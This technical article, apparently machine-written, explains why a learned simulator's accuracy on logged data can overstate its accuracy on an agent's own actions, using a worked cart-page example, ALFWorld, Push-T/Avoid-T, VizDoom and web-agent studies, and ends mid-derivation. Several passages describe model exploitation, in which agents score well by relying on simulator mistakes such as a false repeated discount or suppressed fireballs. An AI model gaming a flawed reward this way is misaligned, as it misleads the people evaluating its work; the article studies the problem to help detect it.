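# Testing learned simulators on an agent's own actions, and why accuracy on logged data is not enough

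## Learned simulators, logged data and the agent's own actions

A learned simulator is a model trained to predict how an environment, such as a website, a program, a game or a robot's surroundings, responds to an action. Much of the literature calls it a world model. An agent practises in the simulator instead of the real environment. Developers usually validate a simulator on recordings of the real environment that they kept out of its training. But the agent rarely behaves like whoever made the recordings, so a simulator that predicts nearly every recorded step correctly can be wrong on most of the agent's steps. Anyone who wants to train or evaluate an agent in a simulator therefore needs to know whether its reported accuracy was measured on recorded steps or on the agent's own.

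### From a page and an action to the next page

In *WebWorld*, Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to simulate a web browser. Given an instruction and the pages and actions so far, the model writes the next page as text, mainly in the form of an accessibility tree, the outline of buttons, fields and labels that browsers also pass to screen readers. If the last action was a click on "Cart", the model should write the outline of a cart page with the right goods and total. It is trained by ordinary text prediction on recorded visits, learning to give high probability to the page that actually came next.

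Other simulators differ in what they generate. *DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu et al., 2026) describes its simulator as a learned web server. The simulator first describes what an action changes, then applies that change to the current page, because a click usually leaves most of the page unchanged. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) uses one model to simulate seven kinds of environment, including terminals, search engines and Android phones. In one example, the agent taps "Buy Now" and the model produces the checkout screen.

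Strictly, these models predict an observation, which is the visible part of the state. The state is everything that determines what can happen next, including things like a shop's stock records, which customers don't see. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which changes the computer's state but may show nothing informative on the screen. Many simulators therefore take the whole history as input, since earlier actions can help them infer what the current page doesn't show.

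Training an agent on the real web is difficult because pages load slowly and sites limit how often a visitor can send requests, as Xiao and colleagues point out. Some actions also cannot be undone, and Ding and colleagues mention unintended purchases, altered accounts and submitted data. An agent that learns by trial and error will make such mistakes repeatedly. The Qwen Team puts less weight on these problems and more on scale and control. A simulator can imitate systems that nobody would let an agent train on, and developers can instruct it to make tasks harder, for instance by returning partial results so that the agent has to ask again.

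Training in a learned simulator can also improve an agent's performance. After training on trajectories produced in WebWorld, a small language model raised its success rate on WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, from 9.8% to 20.7%. In the Qwen Team's search experiments, training in a deliberately perturbed simulator gave a score of 50.3%, against 45.6% for training with a live search engine. A learned simulator can therefore be useful even if it is imperfect, but it is hard to tell when its errors matter.

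### Policies, logs and rollouts

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions. Given the state, it returns an action or a probability for each possible action. In a web agent, the policy is usually a language model. A rollout is the sequence of steps produced when the policy repeatedly acts and receives the result. The website supplies each new page in a real rollout, whereas in a simulated one the simulator predicts the page and the agent acts on that prediction. An error on one page, such as a wrong total, can therefore carry over into everything after it.

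A log is an ordered record of interactions with the real environment, including states, actions and results. The logging policy is whoever or whatever chose the actions, which can be a person, a script, an earlier agent or a mixture of these. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview, calls it the "behavior policy". Xiao and colleagues used a mixture. Some of their data came from crawlers that took random actions for three to ten steps per site, some from language-model agents that explored sites with goals of their own, and some from agents carrying out set tasks, of which the team kept only the successful runs. They also removed steps after which the page showed no change. This makes sense when a page has failed to load, but it would also remove a click that the site was designed to ignore.

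Even an unedited log is missing information at every step. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) observes that web-agent data records only the action taken, along a single path. The log shows what another click on the same page would have done only if somebody made that click on another visit.

To compare a log with an agent, one needs to know how often each situation comes up. Run a policy many times and count how often each pair of state and action occurs: these frequencies are its state-action distribution. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, who tested their methods on a simulated helicopter, use a version that counts later steps for less:

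*D*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − γ) × [*D*₁(*s*, *a*) + γ*D*₂(*s*, *a*) + γ²*D*₃(*s*, *a*) + …]

Here *Dₜ*(*s*, *a*) is the probability that the agent is in state *s* and takes action *a* at step *t*, the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1, and the factor in front makes the frequencies add up to one. For short tasks, an undiscounted count works equally well. In either version, the policy affects the distribution both by choosing the action in each state and by determining, through earlier actions, which states the agent reaches. Coverage is the degree to which a log contains the state-action pairs that the agent will produce.

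### Held-out accuracy and on-policy accuracy

Write *c*(*s*, *a*) for the probability that the simulator predicts correctly when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. An accuracy figure is then a weighted average:

accuracy = sum over all pairs of *D*(*s*, *a*) × *c*(*s*, *a*)

Held-out accuracy is the share of correct predictions on logged steps that the developers kept out of training. On-policy accuracy is the share of correct predictions on the states and actions that the agent under study produces. Each measure gives more weight to the states and actions that occur more often in its data.

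Tests on logged data and tests on the agent's own actions both need a rule for what counts as correct. The Qwen Team's rule is a reasonable one to follow. It requires file contents and computed results to match the real ones exactly, while a timestamp or a process number need only be plausible. Under this rule, the total on a cart page must match exactly because it is a computed result.

An average accuracy can combine very different cases. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, trained a simulator of ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. On held-out steps, it was exactly right 99.7% of the time when the result followed from what the agent had already seen, but 26% when the step revealed new objects. Its overall accuracy therefore depends on how often the agent reveals new objects, for example by opening a new cupboard. That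 frequency changes during training because an improving policy visits new states and proposes new actions. For this reason, Gao and colleagues' full method keeps updating the simulator on the agent's own interactions.

Even a demanding test set may measure only held-out accuracy. Xiao and colleagues built theirs with the same collection pipeline as the training data and kept the two strictly separate. The Qwen Team used recorded runs of five strong models on nine established benchmarks, from sources separate from the training data. This test is harder and shows how well the simulator handles capable agents. But the recorded actions still come from other agents, which chose them before the agent that will train in the simulator had learned anything there.

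### One cart page, two accuracies

In an invented example, a shop's cart page already has a discount code applied. A visitor can check out, change the quantity or apply the code again. The real shop rejects the second application and keeps the price unchanged, but the simulator usually lowers the price again. This fault is plausible because Xiao and colleagues report that their own simulator tends to produce overly optimistic outcomes that suit the agent's action.

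| Action on the cart page | Share of the log | Share of the agent's actions | Simulator correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check out | 90% | 35% | 99% |
| Change quantity | 9% | 5% | 95% |
| Apply the discount code again | 1% | 60% | 10% |

On held-out steps from the log, the accuracy is

0.90 × 0.99 + 0.09 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.891 + 0.0855 + 0.001 = 0.9775,

or 97.8%. Now let an agent train in this simulator with a reward for buying cheaply. Each repeat of the code appears to cut the bill, so training pushes the agent towards it, until 60% of its actions on this page are attempts at the false discount. This is model exploitation: a policy scores well in the simulator by relying on the simulator's mistakes. Accuracy on the agent's steps is

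0.35 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.3465 + 0.0475 + 0.06 = 0.454,

or 45.4%.

Only the weights in the average have changed. The simulator has the same parameters, makes the same predictions and is as accurate on each of the three actions as before, and the shop is the same too.

In 1,000 logged steps on this page, the simulator makes about 22 mistakes, of which 9 involve the discount and another 9 come from ordinary checkouts. In 1,000 of the agent's steps, it makes 546 mistakes, and 540 involve the discount. Completely fixing the discount prediction would raise held-out accuracy by 0.9 of a percentage point, which is easy to overlook in a table of results, but it would raise on-policy accuracy from 45.4% to 99.4% if the agent's behavior stayed the same.

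Statisticians call this kind of change covariate shift, where the inputs a model receives change but the true relation between input and output stays the same. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) gives the example of hospitals whose patients differ demographically but whose symptoms relate to diagnoses in the same way. For a simulator, the input is the history together with the action, and the output is the next page. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) notes that ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on held-back parts of its own data, gives a biased estimate under covariate shift. Testing on more held-out steps from the same log would make the 97.8% figure more precise but would not bring it closer to 45.4%.

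If the shop had begun to accept second discounts, the problem would be different, because the relation itself would have changed and the old log would no longer describe the shop accurately.

### Unfamiliar states, actions and combinations

The cart-page log contains a few examples of the troublesome action, but logs often contain none.

A new state is one that no recorded visitor reached, such as a cart page warning that an item has sold out. A new action is one that no recorded visitor took on any page, such as pressing a gift-wrap button. A new combination is harder to spot, because the state and the action each appear in the log, but never together. For example, the log may hold thousands of visitors entering a discount code on a full-price cart, and thousands of carts with the discount already applied, but no visitor who entered the code on a cart that already had it. The simulator then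 has no example of this combination, and the most common pattern in its data, that entering the code lowers the price, gives the wrong answer in this case.

*Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* (2025) likewise counts an action as outside the data when the logging policy did not choose it in that state, even if the log contains that action in other states. It also describes how such an action can take the agent to states that are not in the log.

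Held-out accuracy does not measure how well a simulator predicts cases missing from the log. For example, removing the second discounts, which make up 1% of the steps in the cart-page log, raises the same simulator's accuracy on the remaining steps to 98.6%.

### The order of the work

In *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a survey centred on robots and vehicles, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that once policies act inside a simulator, accuracy on logged transitions is no longer enough, and the simulator has to be reliable in the states that the policy itself visits. They add that a model used to train a policy cannot be the only means of certifying that policy, because training has optimised the policy against the same model errors that an audit needs to find. Some of the evidence therefore has to come from the real environment, where each step takes time and may carry risk.

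The first step is to decide how much error, and what kind, the intended use can tolerate. This is best done before any results are in, because 97.8% looks reassuring to anyone who has not considered how a wrong price would affect training.

The next step is to use the existing log, which shows which of the agent's actions are rare or absent. Where the log covers the agent's actions well enough, importance weights can turn the simulator's errors on logged data into an estimate of its error on the agent's actions. The weight for a step is the agent's frequency for that step divided by the log's, which is 60 for the second discount in this example.

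The next tests check single steps on actions the agent chose. A replay test takes actions chosen inside the simulator, runs them in the real environment and compares the results. A branch test tries several actions from the same real state and checks the simulator's prediction for each. On the cart page, one real attempt to apply the second discount would reveal the fault. Tests of whole episodes follow, because a simulator can pass single-step tests and still drift from the real environment over a long task.

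If the simulator fails, the developer can update it with the agent's own interactions or, where real interaction is scarce, limit the agent to the actions and states that the simulator predicts well.

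## Why a simulator can pass on logged data and fail for the agent

Anyone who read through the simulator's mistakes on the log would have found the cart-page fault, because the log contained some second discounts, though they were rare. Other faults don't appear in the log. More recordings of the same visitors will help with some of these faults but not others.

### Actions that nobody took

No recorded visitor to a shopping site pressed its gift-wrap button. One simulator of the site predicts that pressing the button adds nothing to the bill, and another predicts that it adds $5. If the two agree on everything else, they are equally accurate on every logged step, and more recordings of visitors who don't press the button won't distinguish them.

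*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) proves the general point with two small environments. In both, the logging policy always takes action 0 and the result is always 0. Action 1 would give 0 in one environment and 1 in the other. The two logs are identical, so no calculation on a log can show which environment produced it.

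A second construction shows how much reward an agent can lose through this ignorance. The familiar action gives a reward of 1/2, while the untried action gives 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. An agent that picks the untried action with probability *p* loses (1 − *p*)/2 on average in the first environment and *p*/2 in the second. For any *p*, at least one of these losses is 1/4 or more. A single real trial of the untried action removes the loss.

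A log can lack outcomes as well as actions. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes simulators that were accurate on held-out recordings but useless for training, because the recordings contained no falls.

### Simulators that ignore the action

A simulator can also be wrong even when the state and action are both common in the logs. If people nearly always do the same thing in a given state, the simulator can predict the next state from the current one and ignore the action. On the cart page, 90% of logged visitors check out, so a simulator that predicted the order page after every click would be right about 90% of the time.

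Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, a benchmark for failures of this kind, give the mathematics. Let *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) be the true probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, and let π(*a* | *s*) be the probability that the logging policy takes that action. Someone who saw only the states in the log would find that *s*′ follows *s* with probability

*M*(*s*′ | *s*) = ∫ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) π(*a* | *s*) d*a*,

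which averages over the logger's habits. A simulator T̂ trained on the log may learn this average instead of the effect of each action:

T̂(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) ≈ *M*(*s*′ | *s*).

The action appears on the left but not on the right. In the extreme case, the environment is deterministic and the logging policy always takes the same action, π(*s*), in state *s*. Then the simulator

T̂(*s*, *a*) = *T*(*s*, π(*s*))

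makes no errors on the log, yet it returns the same prediction for every action. If two actions in that state have different results, the prediction must be wrong for at least one of them.

Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, measure how much a simulator gains from the action by subtracting its prediction error with the action from its error without it. They prove that this gain cannot exceed the mutual information between the action and the next state given the current state, which is how much the action reveals about the next state when the current state is already known. If the current state determines the action throughout a log, this quantity is zero, so a test on that log cannot distinguish a simulator that uses the action from one that ignores it.

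Their experiments suggest that ordinary expert data contains some useful variation, but very little per episode. In a simulated robot-arm task, they trained a simulator on 3,000 expert demonstrations plus 500 episodes collected specifically to vary the action. It followed commands to the arm's gripper as well as a simulator trained on 300,000 expert episodes.

*AnyGoal* tests for this problem by changing the goal while keeping the physics the same. In Push-T, an agent must push a T-shaped block into a fixed position, so in expert recordings an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it. In Avoid-T, the agent must reach one of four corner regions without touching the block. Nam and colleagues trained simulators only on Push-T recordings, then gave each simulator to a planner, which tried out action sequences in it before acting in the real task.

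They also made sure that Avoid-T introduced nothing new when each variable is taken separately. They compared the agent's position, the block's position and angle, and the action with the Push-T data in three ways:

- At least 99% of the values had to fall within the range of the Push-T data. They skipped this check for angles.
- At least 95% had to lie no further from the Push-T average than the 99th percentile of the Push-T data, using a distance that accounts for how coordinates vary together.
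- At least 95% had to lie where the estimated density of Push-T data was no lower than its own first percentile.

Every variable passed. A separate density estimate on all the variables together measured how many of the combinations were rare in Push-T.

| Simulator | What it predicts | Planning success, Push-T | Planning success, Avoid-T | One-step error on Avoid-T, relative to Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
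| LeWorldModel | Learned image features | 84.7% | 27.3% | 1.42 |
| Sensorimotor World Model | Learned features that also reveal the action | 84.7% | 85.3% | 1.59 |
| DINO-WM | Features from a fixed, pretrained image encoder | 74.0% | 11.3% | 1.14 |
| DriftWorld | Pixels | 43.3% | 0% | 0.71 |
| IRASim | Compressed video | 5.3% | 0% | 0.77 |
| Three predictors given the true positions | Positions and angles | 89.3–92.7% | 99.3–100% | 1.19–1.32 |

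Four of the five image-based simulators did worse on Avoid-T, although IRASim was already doing poorly. Their one-step error hardly changed, and for two of them it fell, so even an accuracy test on recordings of the new task would have shown little sign of the decline.

Ignored actions may not explain all of these failures. Much of the image-based simulators' trouble probably comes from errors in interpreting images of familiar objects in unfamiliar arrangements, because the predictors that received true positions learned from the same one-sided recordings and did better on Avoid-T than on Push-T. The Sensorimotor World Model is the exception. It shares LeWorldModel's basic architecture, but its training also requires it to recover the action from two consecutive states, which discourages it from discarding the action's effects.

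Nam and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by holding the state fixed and replacing the recorded action with each of nine alternatives. They measured the average change in the simulator's internal prediction and found that it was smaller in the regions where the goal had most tightly constrained the expert's behavior. Low sensitivity shows where to look for errors but does not prove them, since some actions really do make little difference.

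True positions were no longer enough when the new goal involved unusual contact with the block. In Stack-T, the agent must lay the block across the target in the opposite orientation. Success rates for the three position-based predictors fell to 54.0–70.7%, and their one-step error rose to 70–476 times its Push-T level.

*Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) describes an "identity shortcut" in software simulators, where the simulator produces a screen close to the current one even when the action should have changed a great deal. Copying the current page can score well on average because many clicks change only a small part of it. Recordings of random clicks make it harder for a simulator to ignore the action, because the same page then leads to many different results.

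### What the logger knew

Even a varied log can mislead. For example, a product page may not show whether an item is in stock. Regular customers know because the shop emails them, and they click "Buy" only when the item is available.

Suppose the item is in stock during 500 of 1,000 logged visits. In 400 of these, the customer clicks "Buy" and receives a confirmation. The customer leaves without clicking in the other 100 visits and in all 500 visits when the item is out of stock. The simulator learns that "Buy" leads to a confirmation, which is correct for every logged click. If an agent that gets no emails clicks "Buy" on every visit, it receives 500 confirmations and 500 out-of-stock messages, so the simulator is right half the time.

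The difference is between predicting and intervening. Write *H* for the visible history, *A* for the action and *Y* for the result. The log gives

*P*(*Y* = confirmation | *H*, *A* = buy) = 1,

the share of confirmations among people who chose to click. The agent needs

*P*(*Y* = confirmation | *H*, do(*A* = buy)) = 0.5,

where "do" means that something sets the action regardless of what the customers knew. Stock affects both the click and the result, and the simulator mistakes the resulting correlation for an effect of clicking. Statisticians call this confounding.

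Yu gives a minimal example. A hidden coin toss decides the logger's action. In one environment the result copies the action, while in another it copies the coin toss. The logs are identical and contain both actions equally often, but setting the action to 1 produces a result of 1 every time in the first environment and half the time in the second.

Coverage figures would not reveal the problem on the product page, because 40% of the logged visits include the click. Importance weights based on the visible page would not help either, because the log contains no failed purchase to weight more heavily. The shop has not changed, but the relation between the simulator's visible inputs and what happens next differs between the customers' visits and the agent's, so the problem is not covariate shift in those inputs.

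Prediction and intervention agree under three conditions. First, the recorded result of an action must be the result that setting the action would produce. Second, given the visible history, the logger's choice must be independent of how each action would turn out. Third, the logger must sometimes take each action in question. Including stock in the recorded history would satisfy the second condition here.

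The risk depends largely on who made the log. A crawler that clicks at random has no private knowledge, and a language-model agent has none if the log contains everything it read. Human recordings are riskier because people may know things the log leaves out. Filtering can create the same false pattern even when the logger has no private knowledge. For example, purchases might fail when an item is out of stock. Keeping only successful runs, as Xiao and colleagues did for assigned tasks, would then remove the failed clicks and make "Buy" look more reliable than it is.

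### Training favors errors that raise the score

An agent in training also tries many ways of acting and keeps those that score well. This turns even unbiased errors into a problem.

If 20 plans would each earn exactly 10 in the real environment, a simulator might estimate each plan's value with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A test that averages over the plans finds no bias. But a planner takes the plan with the highest estimate, and the largest of 20 such errors is about 1.87 on average, so the chosen plan appears to earn about 11.87 on average when it actually earns 10. With 1,000 plans, the average overestimate rises to about 3.24.

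Since these plans are equally good, the choice does no harm apart from the inflated score. It does harm when the simulator is less accurate on some plans than on others. Suppose ten well-recorded plans each earn 10, and the simulator's estimates for them have errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. Another ten plans, rarely recorded, each earn 9, and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 2. A rarely recorded plan then has the highest estimate about 95% of the time, and the planner earns 9 instead of 10 by choosing it.

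*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about planning with video simulators. Scoring more candidate actions makes over-optimism more likely, especially for actions that are rare in the training data. Running each candidate several times averages out the randomness of individual rollouts but does not remove the simulator's bias.

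This may also help explain the gap in the Avoid-T results. Nam and colleagues measured prediction error on recorded trajectories, but their planner scored 9,000 candidate sequences in each planning round and favored those that seemed to end closest to the goal.

In the classic demonstration, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game *Doom*. Monsters throw fireballs across a room, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. One network compressed each image into a short code, and a second predicted the next code and whether the player died. Ha and Schmidhuber then trained a small controller entirely inside this simulator and tested it in the real game.

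They repeated this at several temperatures, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into each prediction. The table gives means and standard deviations.

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
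| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller scored nearly perfectly in the simulator but slightly worse than random play in the real game. The simulated scores fall steadily as the temperature rises, while the real scores peak at a temperature of 1.15, so nobody could have found the best setting from the simulated scores.

The simulator had two different faults. *World Models* (2018), a longer version of the study, explains that at a temperature of 0.1 the simulated monsters never fire, whatever the agent does, so a controller can survive without exploiting the simulator. Early experiments gave a clearer case of exploitation, in which the agent found movements that stopped the monsters from firing in some rollouts, or that put out fireballs as they formed. The earlier explanations are unlikely here because the logged player acted at random, so its actions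 neither followed from the state nor reflected private knowledge. Exploitation was easier because the controller could read the simulator's internal memory, which a web agent reading simulated pages normally cannot do.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case as an agent optimizing against the quirks of a neural network. The networks were tiny by current standards, but similar results still turn up. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), a language model plays the user who instructs and replies to an agent. The agent earned higher rewards in training when this simulated user ran at a temperature of 0.1 than at 1.0, but it got worse on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. At 1.0, its benchmark performance held steady or improved.

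Making each simulated step more realistic does not reliably solve this problem. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that a plausible transition can be dangerous if a policy can use it to reach an unrealistically high score. The second discount is an example, because a lower total after entering a code looks normal.

### Predictions fed back as inputs

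A standard held-out test gives the simulator a real history, asks for one prediction, and then returns to the real history for the next step. A simulated rollout has no real history to return to. If each step is correct with probability 0.99, and errors are independent, the chance of 50 correct steps in a row is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

At 97.8%, the cart page's held-out accuracy, the chance is about one in three.

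The calculation can be too pessimistic because some errors don't affect the task. A misspelled product name, for example, may disappear when the agent leaves the page. The calculation can also be too optimistic, because an error such as a wrong total can lead to a page the real shop would never show, such as a cart with a negative total. The simulator has no logged examples of what follows such a page, so its accuracy on the next step may be well below 99%.

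In *WebEvolver*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to simulate web pages and had GPT-4o rate its predictions. The overall rating fell from 72.9% for the first predicted page to 52.3% for the second and 45.3% for the third, then leveled off. Error also accumulates on familiar tasks. On Push-T itself, LeWorldModel's squared error was more than 22 times as large over five consecutive predictions as over one.

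A test can separate the two sources of error by supplying the correct state at every step, as *EnvSimBench* (2026) does for language-model simulators. A good result shows that the simulator handles single steps well, but it does not show how long a rollout can run before the simulator no longer tracks the state correctly.

### When outside knowledge and unrealistic pages are good enough

Yu's proof concerns what can be determined from a log alone. A simulator built on a language model starts with much more information than the log contains, because the model was already trained on vast amounts of text about websites and programs.

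Fang and colleagues give an example from the code-hosting site GitHub. Their simulator had no training examples of a click on the "Sort by" button, yet it produced a menu with the right kind of options, including "Best match" and "Most stars". But its search results differed from the real site's. When the task was to find the most-starred machine-learning projects created since the start of 2023, the real site led the agent to a project with 48,900 stars, while the simulated site led it to a different one with 1,500.

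Outside knowledge can therefore fill gaps in the log where many sites follow the same convention, but it is much less reliable for current facts and for one shop's own rules. Search depends especially heavily on facts, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* lists factual world knowledge as the core capability for simulating it. The log still can't be used to check whether the simulator has guessed correctly about an unrecorded action.

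Fang and colleagues also argue that unrealistic pages are "not a critical issue during training", because the agent is learning to choose actions flexibly and does not need to predict pages perfectly. They suggest that invented content may help by adding variety. Their results give this some support. They simulated attempts at tasks that the agent had failed on real sites, kept the attempts that a language model judged successful, and trained the agent on these together with real ones. The agent then succeeded on 42.5% of 473 tasks from the WebVoyager benchmark, compared with 38.7% after training on the first round of real attempts alone and 39.0% when the synthetic attempts were made without a simulator. But success on GitHub tasks fell from 39.0% to 26.8%.

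The argument is convincing when the invented details do not affect which action is right. For example, an agent can learn to open the top story on a news site even if the headline is made up. But a made-up discount changes which action is best, so an agent cannot learn to shop well from a page that contains one.

The training method also affects how easily an agent can find a simulator's flaws. Fang and colleagues trained their agent to imitate a filtered set of simulated attempts, mixed with real ones, so it had little opportunity to search for flaws. Reinforcement learning gives an agent far more opportunity, because it repeatedly rewards whatever scores well. *EnvSimBench* warns that agents trained in hallucinated environments can learn to optimize for corrupted rewards. Filtering offers limited protection, because a judge that sees only the simulated pages may accept a false order confirmation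 as a success.

Short simulations are safer than long ones. Fang and colleagues also used their simulator to compare possible actions before the agent acted on the real site. Looking two steps ahead, with GPT-4o scoring the outcomes, raised WebVoyager success from 42.5% to 51.4%. The real site supplied the next page after each action, so a simulation error could lead to one bad choice but not carry over into later pages.

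Simulator errors matter most in evaluation. A made-up page that does no harm in training can still make a failed task look like a success, and counting that task as a success inflates the agent's score. Fang and colleagues measured their agent's success on live websites.

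## Deciding how much simulator error the intended use allows

How much error is acceptable depends on what the simulator is for. Suppose a shop simulator adds $5 to every order. It cannot correctly predict what an agent will spend in the real shop, but it would still rank agents that are already trained correctly by spending if each places one order per task. However, an agent trained in the simulator might learn to merge separate orders to avoid a $5 charge that the real shop doesn't make.

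*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six uses for world models and argues that a single evaluation score for all six is hard to defend. The three uses that matter most here are ranking finished agents, looking ahead before an action, and training an agent. In each, the harm depends on how one-step errors turn into errors in a predicted score.

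### From one-step errors to a wrong score

Take an agent with a fixed policy. Let *V*(*s*) be the total discounted reward it collects on average from state *s* onward in the real environment, and V̂(*s*) the total it would collect in the simulator. For simplicity, assume that the simulator has the right reward for each step and can only be wrong about the next state, *s*′. Averaging over the policy's actions in *s*,

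*V*(*s*) = E[*r* + γ*V*(*s*′)], with *s*′ from the real environment,

V̂(*s*) = E[*r* + γV̂(*s*′)], with *s*′ from the simulator.

Subtracting one line from the other, and adding and subtracting the value γV̂(*s*′) at the real next state, gives

*V*(*s*) − V̂(*s*) = E[*b*(*s*, *a*)] + γ E_real[*V*(*s*′) − V̂(*s*′)],

where *b*(*s*, *a*) = γ × (E_real[V̂(*s*′)] − E_sim[V̂(*s*′)]).

The term *b* is the one-step error in units of score: how much V̂ changes when the real next state replaces the predicted one. The last term is the original gap again, one step later, at a state that the real environment produced. Repeating the same split at every later step leaves only a sum of one-step errors. If *J*(π) and Ĵ(π) are the policy's real and simulated scores, averaged over starting states, then

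*J*(π) − Ĵ(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × sum over all pairs of *D*(*s*, *a*) × *b*(*s*, *a*).

Here *D* is the agent's own state-action distribution in the real environment. The log doesn't appear in the equation. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) states the result in this exact form. The result is a version of the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002.

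The lemma more often appears as a bound. It measures a prediction error by the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of every possible next state. The distance is 0 for a perfect prediction and 2 when the simulator is certain of the wrong page. With rewards between 0 and 1, no total can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so

|*J*(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ γ / (2(1 − γ)²) × (average L1 distance on the agent's steps).

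With a discount of 0.95, the highest possible total is 20. Suppose a deterministic simulator, which always predicts a single next state, is right on 99% of the agent's steps. The average L1 distance is then 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, and the bound is 190 × 0.02 = 3.8. Counting gives the same number, because about 20 steps matter, 1% of them go wrong, and each wrong step can change the total by at most the 19 points still to come.

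Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found some slack in this. The usual proof lets the simulator go wrong afresh at every step, even in rollouts that have already left the real path, so it can count more than 100% of the probability as misplaced. They tracked the share that still agrees with the real environment, which is at least 0.99*ᵗ* after *t* steps if the L1 distance is no more than 0.02 in every state. Their bound for this case is

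20 − 1/(1 − 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 3.19.

No tighter general bound exists. In the worst case, the real environment gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, while the simulator has a 1% chance per step of falling into a state that gives no reward. A 1% error rate can therefore make a predicted score wrong by 16% of its range, even when that rate holds everywhere.

### Ranking finished agents

A ranking depends only on the difference between two agents' scores. Subtracting the exact equation for agent μ from the one for agent π gives the error in that difference:

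[*J*(π) − *J*(μ)] − [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(μ)] = 1/(1 − γ) × (average *b* for π − average *b* for μ).

If both agents suffer equally from the simulator's mistakes, the right-hand side is zero and their order is correct, however wrong both scores are.

Ariq and Ahmad tested this on two simulated robots, a cheetah and a walker, with 45 policies for each. The simulator ranked about 98% of the pairs of cheetah policies correctly, and about 90% of the walker pairs. Picking the best policy was harder. For the walker, the normalized shortfall of the chosen policy rose from 0.047 to 0.083 as the number of candidates grew from 8 to 32, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a policy whose performance the simulator greatly overestimates. For the cheetah, the shortfall was tiny and shrank as the pool grew.

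They also trained ten policies per task a little further inside the same simulators. Real scores fell by an average of 22 points for the cheetah and 29 for the walker, compared with ranges of about 75 and 147 points among the original policies. Simulated scores did not rise on average either, so simple model exploitation does not explain the drop. Still, a simulator that ranks existing agents well can be unsuitable for training new ones.

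Shared errors can also be tolerable in robotics. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a video simulator ranked eight versions of a robot policy accurately, although the success rates it predicted were too low for all of them. But errors that grow with an agent's ability are dangerous. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares two video simulators on eight policies, using a conventional physics simulator in place of the real environment. One simulator ranked all eight correctly and was off by 2.8 percentage points on average. The other had a high rank correlation of 0.90, but it underrated the three strongest policies, which matter most when choosing one to deploy, by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points.

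Rank correlation also ignores how large the real gap is between agents whose order is reversed. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) therefore adds the mean maximum rank violation, which penalizes each reversed pair by the real gap between the two agents, takes the largest penalty for each agent, and averages these across agents. Suppose three agents really succeed 80%, 78% and 40% of the time. Swapping the top two or the bottom two gives the same rank correlation, 0.5, but the violation is (2 + 2 + 0)/3 ≈ 1.3 points for the top two and (0 + 38 + 38)/3 ≈ 25.3 points for the bottom two.

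Developers who want to know why agents fail need a simulator that reproduces the types of failure accurately, as well as the ranking of agents. In *WorldFailBench* (2026), the simulator whose success rates agreed best with the reference had a correlation with it of 0.597 for success, but only 0.456 for planning failures and 0.348 for execution failures.

### Looking ahead before an action

An agent that looks ahead uses the simulator to rank actions rather than agents. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text simulators, distinguishes systems that choose actions based on the simulator's predictions from systems that only use the predictions to screen actions the policy has already proposed. The quality of the predictions limits how well both kinds of system can perform.

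All the candidate actions start from the same real state, so an error that affects their scores equally doesn't change which one is chosen. If each candidate's predicted score is off by at most *e*, the chosen action is at most 2*e* worse than the best one, because the best may look *e* worse than it is and the chosen one *e* better. A simulator that ignores the action can't rank the candidates, because it predicts the same result for all of them.

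Average accuracy is a poor guide to this use as well, because one overrated candidate is enough to make the decision wrong. On the cart page, a search for the lowest bill would usually pick the false second discount, however well the simulator predicts checkouts.

### Training an agent

Training is the hardest use to guarantee, because the policy doesn't exist until the simulator has shaped it. Ross and Bagnell analyze the simplest procedure: collect one log, fit a simulator, train a policy π̂ inside it, and deploy that policy. Their Theorem 3.1 compares π̂ with any other policy π′. It counts costs instead of rewards, so lower is better:

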